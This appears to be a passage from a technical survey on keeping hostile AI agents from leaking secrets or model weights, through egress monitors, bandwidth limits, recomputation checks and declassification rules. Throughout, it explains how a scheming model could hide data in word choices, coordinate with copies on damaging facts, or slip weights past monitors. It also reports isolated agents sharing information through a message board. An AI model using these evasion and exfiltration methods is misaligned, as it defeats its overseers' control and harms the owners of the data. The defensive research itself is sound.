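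Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested two timing defenses on messages leaving an AI agent. Rounding the send times left about a fifth of the test channel open. Enforcing a minimum interval between messages reduced the measured leak to zero, because the simulated attacker sent messages faster than the monitor released them, so they came out evenly spaced. An agent that sends less often would leave visible gaps. The monitor can fill these with dummy traffic, but that feature is off by default.

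### Why reading the text is not enough

A schedule can fix when a message leaves and how long it is, but the planner still chooses the words. Wherever several wordings would be acceptable, that choice can carry information like any other. A memo that offers 100 independent choices between two equally good options has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, so it can carry up to 100 bits without a single wrong or unusual sentence. In general,

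I(secret; message) ≤ H(message),

where H(message) is the entropy of the message, which measures how uncertain the receiver is about its exact text before reading it. The bound is zero only if the receiver could have predicted every word.

It is natural to hope that a careful reader, human or machine, could spot a message with something hidden in it. Let P(m) be the probability that an honest model writes message m, and Q(m) the probability that a leaking model writes it. If

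P(m) = Q(m) for every m,

then any filter that looks only at the message raises an alarm equally often for both models. It can catch 10% of the leaks only by also blocking 10% of honest messages. The leak lies in how the choice of message depends on the secret, and a filter that sees one message has no way to observe that.

Cryptographers have shown that a sender can come close to this ideal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that schemes for doing so exist if basic cryptography does, and that for language models they can carry nearly as many bits as the entropy of the text. These schemes assume a program that controls how the text is sampled. A model that has only its ordinary way of choosing words would probably do worse, but this isn't certain enough to support a guarantee.

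Inspection is still useful because it catches direct copying and clumsy attempts, which may be all a hostile model can manage without a prepared receiver. But to put a firm limit on the leak, the designer has to restrict the number of possible messages or keep the secret out of the planner's context.

### An egress monitor with a capacity ledger

Metere accepts that detection alone will fail and proposes a monitor, published in May 2026, that tries to reduce the number of ways a message can vary. The monitor sits at the single point where an agent's messages leave the system. It is designed for an agent that is trying to leak data and knows about the defence, but it relies on the software running the agent being sound.

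Each message passes through up to ten stages, each of which can approve, rewrite, delay or cancel it. The first stage removes variation that a reader would not notice. It strips invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and puts the fields of structured data into a standard order. Later stages standardise spacing and punctuation, and replace synonyms, contractions and passive constructions with one standard form. In an optional stage, a language model rephrases the whole message using a fixed prompt.

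The ledger gives each destination an allowance of covert bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how many bits a message could hide and deducts that number from the allowance. For example, n characters of base64, a common way to write binary data as text, can hold at most 6n bits. Once the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

To measure what still gets through, Metere built fifteen working attacks for text, timing, images and sound, each with a matching receiver. An attack embeds random bits in a message, the monitor processes the message, and the receiver tries to recover the bits. Metere reports the mutual information I(X; Y) between embedded and recovered bits rather than the shortcut 1 − H(a), where a is the receiver's accuracy. In a finite test, a receiver that is only guessing may score 48% rather than 50%, and the shortcut would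 then give a nonexistent leak of about 0.001 bits per signal. Metere corrects the estimate for small samples and sets negative results to zero, so it could miss a very small real leak.

With every stage active, the measured leak was zero for fourteen of the fifteen attacks. The exception used the average brightness of images. The monitor can't standardise brightness without ruining the pictures, so it rounds the value to one of eight levels, which limits this channel to 3 bits per image.

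The default settings perform much worse. They make only changes that remove nothing a reader would see, and they block recognisable passwords and keys. The other stages only log what they find. With these settings, the monitor reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average. Four channels, including spacing and the choice of synonyms, stayed completely open, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

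The zero result applies only to those attacks, which Metere wrote for a product made by Metere's own company. None of them encoded data in the choice of which facts to report. A planner can choose which of several true facts to include in a summary, and a stage that preserves meaning will preserve that choice. Metere didn't measure the rephrasing model, which would replace the planner's wording but is also supposed to keep the meaning. The defender would need to trust that model, because a hostile one could put its own signals into the new text.

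The ledger has the same limitation, because a scanner can calculate the capacity of a base64 block but not the number of acceptable paragraphs the planner chose from. The only safe approach for ordinary prose is to count the full size of the message, and a few sentences would then use up any allowance small enough to protect a key. Metere also notes that one bit always remains, since the agent can choose whether to send a message.

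### Weights and the arithmetic of rate limits

A limit that counts the full size of every message is far too loose to protect a key, but it may be tight enough to protect a model's weights, which are much larger. Labelling the output can't protect the weights, since all of it would carry the same label. Noninterference doesn't work as a standard either, since it would require that customers see no change when the weights are replaced. The defender can, however, limit the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

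Ryan Greenblatt made the case for this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* in February 2024. The argument rests on the size of weight files. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at a rate of R bits per second the theft takes

T = 8 × 10¹² / R seconds.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Compression normally has to leave a model that runs fast, but a thief only needs to be able to restore the model later. Brown and Mazeika (*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*) found that compression designed for theft could shrink a model by up to 16 times with little loss. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) apply the idea to smuggling weights out of a data centre.

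| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte | Compressed 16 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 16 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 100 gigabytes per day | 10 days | 15 hours |
| 1 terabyte per day | 1 day | 1.5 hours |

A company that serves customers can't choose the top rows for its whole service. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out that the limit has to leave room for the data customers are paying for. They estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte, so with a limit alone, the whole model could leave in roughly one day. Compressing customers' text before the limit is applied would allow a lower limit.

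A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* fairly objected that a thief who sent as much data as the limit allows would have to stop answering customers, and somebody would surely notice within a day. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only spare capacity or hide data in ordinary-looking replies. The limit therefore works best with an alarm that forces the thief to go slowly. It also has to cover the total from all machines, since Rinberg and colleagues describe an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

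How slow a leak must be to be tolerable depends on the defender. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks and give a response team time to intervene, and leaks that take months or years, by which time the model may be obsolete.

### Limits that laboratories have adopted

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had put "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights, as part of ASL-3, the safeguards it had adopted for its more capable models. It described the limits as more experimental than most of the other safeguards. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out undetected, even from badly compromised systems. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.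 It said it might later have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the limits first among ten notable controls and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary of the next report, says that all ten controls were still in place in August and that Anthropic had withheld its caveats on six of them. Anthropic doesn't give a rate for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how much they would slow a theft.

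ASL-3 is not meant to stop nation-state attackers or what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. A hostile model working as an agent on those systems would have much the same access. A bandwidth limit would still apply to the model, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the ASL-3 protections as a whole would stop such an insider.

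OpenAI has disclosed less. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that the company restricts outgoing traffic to protect unreleased weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that OpenAI's internal systems blocked internet connections by default and that the company had cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks.

A limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and brings a real improvement on high-risk tasks. That many transcripts would be a tiny part of a day's traffic under any limit high enough to serve customers.

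### Checking outputs by recomputing them

If the permitted traffic is itself the channel, the defender can try to reduce what each reply can carry. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the server's software picks one with the help of random numbers generated from a seed. Someone with the same weights, input and seed should get the same token. Rinberg and colleagues use this to catch a server that an attacker has taken over and that alters replies to smuggle out the weights:

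1. A gateway logs every input, reply and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of the logged replies, in a way the attacker can't predict.
3. The trusted server processes each sampled reply in a single pass, which is much cheaper than generating it again, and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. It flags tokens that differ by more than normal computing noise can explain, and people investigate.

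The noise arises because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one wins. The checker therefore has to accept a small set of tokens, A_t, at each position t, and the reply can carry at most

Σ log₂ |A_t| bits.

In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those positions had two plausible tokens, a 500-token reply could carry about 10 bits of hidden data. An unchecked server that could choose any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could send about 8,600 bits in a reply of the same length.

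Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited a hidden leak to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing one terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives a false alarm rate of under 0.01 in one place and 0.01% in another, which is a large difference for a service that produces billions of tokens.

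False alarms were a serious problem in a follow-up from October 2026, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr found that between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. The earlier paper had left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens. They tested an alarm that went off at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. With streams of 250 honest replies, it went off on every stream from three of the four models and on 98% of streams from the fourth. It also missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed.

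Their own monitor accumulates evidence over whole replies. In simplified form, it starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply j by

1 + λ_j (A_j − q).

Here A_j is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch too large to be common when the server is honest and 0 otherwise, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain such a mismatch. The weight λ_j is never negative and depends only on earlier replies. For an honest server, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The full monitor averages seven such scores for mismatches of different sizes. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that q is a bad estimate brings the total false-alarm risk to 1%, provided the prompts and hardware stay similar to those used for calibration.

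This monitor caught every attack by a server without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed could stay closer to the normal noise. On one model the monitor caught all such attackers when they leaked 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 replies, even at 0.030. At that rate, a server that sends a terabyte of text a day would take nearly three years to leak a terabyte of weights, assuming four bytes per token. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 replies of the length used in the tests.

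Both papers deal with a hijacked server rather than a hostile model. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defence if a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. The trusted server runs the same weights on the same input, so any leak produced by the model itself will also appear in the recomputed reply, and the two will match. Recomputation helps against a hostile model only if the model has gained control of the server software and is altering replies there. If an agent instead reads the weight file through one of its tools and writes parts of it into its replies, the defence has to be a label or an access rule on the file, backed by the limit on total outgoing data.

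## Why a small leak can do large harm, and what several copies add

A capacity limit restricts how many bits can leak, but the harm from a leak doesn't always depend on its size. Such a limit can protect a weight file, since a thief with a hundredth of the file has nothing that runs. It is much less useful for a secret such as a planned merger. A dishonest trader needs only one bit to learn whether the merger is planned, and most useful agents send enough output to leak that much.

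### The strategic confinement argument

Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem. He starts from the customer who can judge only whether a bill looks plausible, and whose one remaining protection is a limit on capacity. The argument then has five steps:

1. Some capacity remains. Nobody can fully certify a learnt agent or predict its exact output, so a designer can reduce what it could signal but can't bring that to zero while the agent stays useful.
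2. The sender is strategic. It can read the whole record, work out which fact would do the most damage, and send that one.
3. Many records contain a short fact that accounts for most of the possible harm, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.
4. The sender and the receiver can both settle on that fact without discussing it, because it stands out to anyone who knows enough about the world. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point.
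5. The channel therefore has to carry only the fact's value. For a yes-or-no fact, that takes one bit.

The limit on how much information can leak still holds, but it no longer implies a limit on harm. Designers of ordinary software could usually ignore the difference, because a program does not select a customer's credit score over a random fragment of the record.

Schroeder de Witt partly accepts the objection that this is only compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook, and notes that the classical theory already allowed for any code. His point is that a strategic sender compresses the data to keep whatever does the most damage.

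He says a designer could argue that a small leak would do little harm if any one of three conditions held: the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the shared understanding they need to settle on a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most damaging fact (roughly the number of bits needed to convey it).

Against a hostile model, the designer must assume that the sender is strategic. The capacity condition is also weaker than it looks. If the merger is equally likely to happen or not, its entropy is one bit. A channel that carries half a bit in total satisfies the condition, yet the receiver can still be right 89% of the time. To limit the receiver's accuracy to 60%, the designer would have to keep the total below 0.03 bits. A designer should instead use the stricter test that Schroeder de Witt uses elsewhere in the note, which requires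 the channel to carry almost no information about the fact.

### Two leaks of one bit

Researchers in quantitative information flow look for measures of leakage that reflect the actual threat. In 2009 most of them used Shannon's measure, which averages over everything that might happen. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed how badly an average can mislead. Applied to a 256-bit key, his example compares two programs:

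- One reveals the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise reveals almost nothing.
- The other always reveals the last 33 bits and nothing else.

An attacker who sees the first program's output gets the entire key at least one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second program's output still has 223 bits to guess. Yet by Shannon's measure the second program leaks slightly more, 33 bits compared with 32.2.

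Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. He called this the vulnerability:

V(X) = the probability of the most likely value of X.

If V(X | Y) is the average chance of a correct guess after seeing the output Y, then

min-entropy leakage = log₂ ( V(X | Y) / V(X) ).

By this measure the first program leaks about 253 bits and the second still leaks 33.

Two one-bit leaks can differ greatly in value to an attacker. Suppose the first raises the chance of guessing a 20-bit secret from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1 in 524,288, and the second reveals whether a merger will happen, when the odds were even. Both double the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, so both have a min-entropy leakage of exactly one bit. If a correct guess is worth $1 million in each case, the first leak is worth about 95 cents to the attacker and the second is worth $500,000.

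Part of the problem is that min-entropy leakage rewards only an exact guess of the whole secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, replaced this with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value to the attacker of guess w when the secret is x. The attacker might profit from guessing one part of the secret, or a property of it. If πₓ is the probability of x before the leak, the attacker's best expected gain is

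V_g = max over w of Σₓ πₓ g(w, x).

The g-leakage is log₂ of the ratio of this gain after the leak to the gain before it. If the merger is one line in a long file, an attacker who cares only about the merger gains nothing from a random bit elsewhere in the file, so that bit has a g-leakage of zero, while the merger bit has a g-leakage of one. A strategic sender is one that picks its output with g in mind.

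The choice of gain function g matters even for a single yes-or-no fact. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a cancer test on a person with a 0.8% chance of having the disease. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. "No cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But a positive result raises the chance of cancer to about 9%, which an insurer might pay to know. With a gain function that puts more weight on the rare case, the test leaks about 0.87 bits.

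The 2014 paper considers the difference between the attacker's gains before and after a leak, as well as their ratio. The difference distinguishes the 95-cent leak from the $500,000 one. The paper suggests, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the difference and the ratio are large.

### What a limit still guarantees

Schroeder de Witt points out that in quantitative information flow the analyst fixes the gain function in advance, whereas a strategic sender can look for the most damaging fact itself. A result from the 2012 paper partly answers this. If an observer can see at most n different outputs, then for any prior probabilities and any gain function that is never negative,

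gain after the leak ≤ n × gain before it.

A limit of B bits means the sender can produce at most 2^B different outputs. Such a leak multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most 2^B, whichever fact the sender chooses, so the defender doesn't need to guess that fact. How much protection the limit gives depends on how small the chance was before the leak.

| Secret | Chance of a correct guess before | After at most 1 bit | After at most 10 bits |
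| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256-bit random key | 1 in 2²⁵⁶ | 1 in 2²⁵⁵ | 1 in 2²⁴⁶ |
| 20-bit secret | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 524,288 | 1 in 1,024 |
| One name from a list of 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | certain |
| Merger at even odds | 1 in 2 | certain | certain |

The bound requires a count of possible outputs, so a limit on Shannon's average would not do.

Limits on leakage therefore still work for long random keys, as long as the total leaked stays well below the length of the key, because no short summary of a random key would let a thief do most of the damage. They also work for model weights, where the harm is spread over trillions of bits and a thief needs nearly all of them. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the classical reasoning holds when harm is spread out in this way.

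The harm from a small database leak depends on what the attacker wants. Alvim and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, and a leak that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. An attacker who wants the whole list gains almost nothing, because the chance of guessing it rises only from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who wants any single account, the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The leak measures 10 bits in both cases. A limit that prevents the theft of a hospital's whole patient database may therefore do nothing to protect one well-known patient.

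### Does the receiver know what the bit means?

One bit of information about a merger is useless to someone who doesn't know that it is a signal or which question it answers. If the model acts alone, nobody is waiting for that bit, and the argument doesn't apply until a receiver appears. If there is a willing receiver, the defender can try to reduce the information that the receiver and the model share.

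Information theory gives an idea of what that would achieve. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, consider a sender and a receiver who disagree about which messages are likely. Let P(m) be the sender's probability for message m and Q(m) the receiver's. If their estimates differ by at most a factor of α in either direction, so that

Q(m)/α ≤ P(m) ≤ αQ(m) for every m,

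then the sender can always get the message across with about 2 log₂ α extra bits, and in the worst case no error-free scheme can do much better. If the two sides accept a small probability ε of failure, the extra cost falls to about log₂ α + log₂(1/ε).

If the two sides disagree by a factor of 1,000, they need about 20 extra bits, or 17 if they accept a 1% chance of failure. That could stop a leak if the defender allows only 10 bits in total, but it makes hardly any difference if the defender allows 10,000. These figures assume that the two sides already share a coding scheme and a long random string. When they share the string only imperfectly, or not at all, the known schemes need many more bits, but nobody has proved that this is unavoidable.

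Experiments suggest that language models have a lot in common to begin with. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, asked more than 20 models to pick the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family did better still. They did worse than people when the obvious choice depended on culture or on common sense about numbers.

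*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded each model for giving the same answer as another copy of itself. The copies matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. Pairing different models or raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered the rate, but the models still matched more often than people did. Telling a model its partner's identity made little difference, so a defender would probably gain little by hiding it.

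The experiments used short, simple questions. None tested whether two models would pick out the same damaging fact in a confidential file, the ability Schroeder de Witt's argument depends on. In a file about a merger, though, the choice may be so obvious that it takes little skill.

An organisation can choose which model it runs and how, but the receiver can use any model on the market, including the same one. Reducing shared understanding is therefore worth doing where it is easy, but it doesn't justify assuming that a small leak is harmless.

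### Does growing capability favour the sender?

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as models improve, even though monitors will improve too. He argues that a better monitor reduces the number of bits that get out, because it reads messages more accurately, probes agents more cleverly and finds more channels to narrow, but a better sender picks more harmful bits. Probing may also stop working, since an overseer can't pass as the receiver if agents can check who they are dealing with.

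Some evidence favours the monitor. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures hidden content by how much more a message helps its intended receiver than a trusted observer of similar ability. In the paper's experiments, the difference was close to zero when both could decode the message equally well, and it shrank when the observer had more time to think. But the experiments used artificial encodings, and the method requires the defender to see how the receiver acts on the message while the test is running, so it would miss a trader who buys shares a month later.

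It is also unclear whether more capable models are better at settling on the same choice. Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't help, and sometimes made coordination worse. In a test of 14 models, described below, coordination didn't improve with general ability either. More capable models are probably better at the separate skills of choosing the most damaging fact and encoding it well.

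Schroeder de Witt's claim seems plausible for monitors that read messages and unproven for shared understanding. It doesn't apply to limits that hold whatever the sender does. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit whether a weak model or a strong one gives it, and a planner that has had no access to the merger file, directly or through answers about it, can't leak its contents. Defences against more capable models should rely more on limits of this kind.

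### What several copies add

Companies run many copies of one model at once. A threat model has to specify which of them might cooperate, and at least four cases are relevant to information flow:

- The planner and the quarantined model inside one agent may be copies of the same model, as they were in FIDES's tests.
- Parallel sessions may have access to the same secret, and an outsider may collect a little from each.
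- Sessions at different times may be connected through stored files or memory.
- A copy inside the organisation may be signalling to a copy outside it, which anyone can rent if the model is on sale.

The copies do not need to agree on anything beforehand in any of these cases. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same choices in the same situation. A security argument that treats them as independent parties, each unlikely to misbehave, can therefore be badly wrong.

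In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated shared information through a message board. Tan, Olhava and colleagues then built a game to measure how such cooperation grows with the number of copies (*More than Independent*, 2026). The copies take the same quiz, each with only some of the answers in its private notes. The prompt forbids sharing, but all the copies can write to a wiki. The wiki has no index, so one copy finds another's answer only if both happen to choose the same page title. The answers are random numbers, so no copy can answer from prior knowledge. The collusion rate is the share of answers missing from a copy's notes that it gets right after reading another copy's page.

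Averaged over five open models, the collusion rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, it ranged from 13% to 93% across models. For groups of up to 16 copies, the researchers could predict the rate to within about two percentage points from the behaviour of pairs. With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. In two of them, the researchers traced this to the copies' reactions to what others had already written. A developer who tests only pairs may therefore underestimate how much a large group will collude.

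Tan and colleagues also compared groups of 16 copies of each of 14 models, with and without the rule against sharing. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule, but did so 55% of the time without it. The second figure is more relevant because a hostile model would ignore the rule, although two newer Claude models hardly colluded even without it. None of the models was trying to leak anything to an outsider, so the results are evidence about shared habits, not intent.

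Mixing models reduces collusion. In one comparison, two copies of Gemma 3 27B chose the same title with probability 0.64 and two copies of Qwen3-8B with probability 0.30, but one of each did so with probability 0.054. Every mixed group colluded less than the weighted average of the corresponding single-model groups. For groups split evenly between these two models, the reduction was 15 percentage points with four copies but only 6 with 16, because copies of the same model still coordinated with each other. A designer can therefore choose different models for components that must not cooperate, such as the planner and the quarantined model. Mixing is less useful for a thousand parallel sessions, unless sessions that run the same model also have no shared place to write.

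### One budget per secret

Suppose a designer lets each session leak at most 10 bits about a secret. One session is too little to leak a whole 256-bit key, but 26 sessions can leak up to 260 bits, which is enough. A thousand sessions can leak up to 10,000 bits, or 39 such keys.

Adding up the leaks from each session gives only an upper limit, because the sessions may leak the same information. If every session leaks the same ten bits, the receiver learns only ten. Smith's example shows how much this overlap matters. A password check and a test of whether a secret number is above some value each leak at most one bit. A series of k password checks has only k + 1 possible outcomes, so 1,000 checks leak about 10 bits altogether. But k well-chosen comparisons can have 2^k outcomes, so 20 are enough to reveal all of a 20-bit secret.

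Copies might be poor at dividing a long secret among themselves. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded copies for giving different answers, the copies still gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. But a defender can't count on this overlap, because a sender that wastes a session loses only time.

Repetition helps the sender when the secret is short. Suppose noise limits each session's signal about the merger to 60% accuracy, or about 0.03 bits. If the errors are independent, a receiver who goes with the majority of 101 sessions' signals will be right about 98% of the time. The sessions only need to choose the same fact to leak, which copies of the same model tend to do.

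The cumulative budget that limits a planner's repeated questions about hidden data therefore has to cover every session by every copy, for as long as the secret matters. For each session, the software should deduct the most that session could have leaked about the secret, and it should do this before it releases an answer. Otherwise two sessions running at the same time could both use the last bit left in the budget.

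The budget for a secret also has to cover data derived from it. A summary of the merger file should count against the same budget as the file itself, and the software could apply the right budgets if each piece of data carried a label listing the secrets behind it. Related data is harder to handle, because an outsider might infer the merger from the directors' travel bookings. Alvim and colleagues proved that a channel's capacity also limits what it reveals about a secret that never passed through it, however that secret is related to the data that did. The owner can therefore bound the leak about the merger by adding up the amounts counted for all the data that bears on it, but must first work out which data that is.

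Metere's ledger instead gives each destination an allowance that refills over time. Receivers at separate destinations can combine what they receive, and an allowance of 10 bits a day would let out a 256-bit key in 26 days. Refilling makes sense for model weights, where the aim is to delay a thief. For a key, the allowance should reset only when the owner replaces the key.

A shared account can become a channel. A session that has read a secret can signal something about it by using up the allowance for some harmless file. Another session may then notice that its request for that file is refused. To prevent this, the software can give each session a fixed share before the session reads anything. But with many sessions the shares become too small to use, since 10 bits divided among a thousand sessions leaves a hundredth of a bit for each. In practice, the owner would have to choose a few sessions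 that may ask about the secret and keep the rest away from it.

For a yes-or-no fact such as the merger, even a total budget of one bit is too much. The owner has to set the budget to zero, so a session that has learnt anything about the merger can't do anything an outsider could observe unless somebody authorises the release.

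## Releasing information: reviewers, approvals and the lessons of human insiders

A company planning a merger has to tell its bank, its lawyers and eventually the public. An agent that helps with this work must send out information derived from a secret, so someone has to authorise its declassification. A hostile planner has good reason to target that authorisation, because an authorised release passes every label check.

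### What, who, where and when

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts proposed release policies by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that answers only one of them can leave a large security hole. Their example is a rule that lets a system log up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. The rule limits what the system releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can request different digits each time and learn a 16-digit number in four purchases.

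The table applies the four questions to an agent with a hostile planner.

| Question | A possible rule | The weakness if the planner has a say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What? | Release only the average salary | The planner chooses whose salaries go into the average |
| Who? | Only the file's owner may release it | The planner acts with the owner's authority |
| Where? | All releases go through one small program | The program sends whatever the planner gives it |
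| When? | Release the file after payment arrives | The planner reports that payment has arrived |

For the first question there is a precise definition, delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers proposed. The policy lists the expressions that a program may reveal, such as the average of a salary table. A program C satisfies the policy if, for any two starting states s₁ and s₂,

s₁ =_L s₂ and e(s₁) = e(s₂) for every listed expression e implies Cs₁ ≈_L Cs₂.

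This is noninterference for an observer who already knows the listed values. Suppose a hostile planner writes a program that overwrites every salary with Alice's and then publishes the average. The program fails the test, because two tables with the same original average can contain different salaries for Alice.

Delimited release does not account for how hard it is to recover a secret from a released value. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program that is allowed to release a password's hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. If no other password has the same hash, the program can then publish the password itself and still satisfy the definition. Anyone using this definition to check code from an untrusted planner should therefore keep hashed and encrypted secrets off the list of values that may be released.

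### When the attacker influences the release

Robust declassification, the idea behind FIDES's exception for trusted contexts, answers the question of who. It requires that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate a violation with a single line:

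p := u × s

Anyone can read p, the value s is secret, and the attacker controls u. If u starts at 0, an attacker who only watches sees 0 and learns nothing, but one who sets u to 1 can read the secret.

Sabelfeld and Sands point out that robust declassification accepts as intended any leak that the attacker has not influenced. If the planner is hostile, its choices have to count as the attacker's influence, so the property forbids every release in which the planner affects the data or the decision to release it.

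Developers usually get around such a restriction by endorsing untrusted data as trusted after some check. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, showed that this creates another vulnerability. In their example, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an honest auctioneer, and the labels prevent anyone else from seeing a bid until both bidders agree. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but the labels allow him to submit "Alice's bid plus one" because the result is as secret as the original. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by one. The auctioneer can read both bids but cannot tell whether Bob chose 101 himself or derived it from Alice's 100.

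Their remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Adding robust declassification gives a property called nonmalleable information flow. Kanniwadi and Myers define this family of properties by comparing attackers. A program has one of these properties if, for every real attacker, some weaker attacker could achieve the same result.

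| Property | Can the weaker attacker read public data? | Can it alter untrusted data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noninterference | no | no |
| Robust declassification | yes | no |
| Transparent endorsement | no | only with values of its own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | yes | only with values of its own |

"Values of its own" rules out Bob's trick of computing a bid from data he cannot read.

Eve would be in Bob's position if she had a hostile planner working for her inside the company. She cannot read the merger file, but through the planner she can supply text that depends on it. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that in their programming language, data that is both secret and untrusted must stay secret and untrusted. If the developer labels the planner's output as untrusted, this result covers everything the planner writes after reading the file. No sequence of endorsements and declassifications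 in such a program can release that text, even if an honest person makes each decision. If an organisation lets a reviewer approve the text anyway, the guarantee no longer applies and the organisation is relying on the reviewer's judgement.

A release can stay within the guarantee if the work happens in a different order:

1. Before the planner reads the file, it proposes a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the two boards have agreed on a price, and names the recipient.
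2. Alice approves or rejects the proposal. It is untrusted, but it can't contain anything from the file, so nothing in it is hidden from her.
3. Ordinary trusted code looks up the answer and sends it.

Alice might still approve an unwise question, but the planner cannot tailor the question to what the file says. The method works best when the answer is in a database field. If a model has to find the answer in prose, a hostile model can give a false answer in the correct format.

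Kanniwadi and Myers also give reviewers a reason to concentrate on release points. In a program that passes their type checker, an attacker can achieve nothing more than it could by supplying values at endorsements and reading the results of declassifications. Programmers had long audited code on this assumption, which now has a computer-checked proof for a small language. The result suits an agent that writes its whole plan in advance, but not one that chooses each call as it goes, because then there is no program to check.

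### A second model as reviewer

Fixed rules work well for simple releases because they allow no exceptions, however persuasive the request. Typed answers also limit the number of bits released. But ordinary prose has no fixed format, so someone has to judge whether a message reveals too much.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, give this job to a second model. Their system, FlowSeal, protects private records held by a personal agent. Software outside the agent's model intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. If the agent has read protected records and the owner has not approved the recipient, the software calls a separate model, the checker. The checker receives only the records and the proposed text, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED without giving a reason. Text c may go to destination d if

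label(c) ⊑ label(d) or check(c, d) = SAFE.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved destination unless the checker makes a mistake. The labels ensure that the check takes place, but the guarantee still depends on how reliable the checker is.

The paper assumes a trustworthy agent that outsiders try to trick. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a list that mixes true and invented claims about a person. The agent deletes the invented claims and never writes anything sensitive, but the remaining entries reveal which claims are true. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked, first when the agent had only written instructions about consent, and then with FlowSeal.

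| Attack | Instructions only | FlowSeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the agent to fill in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
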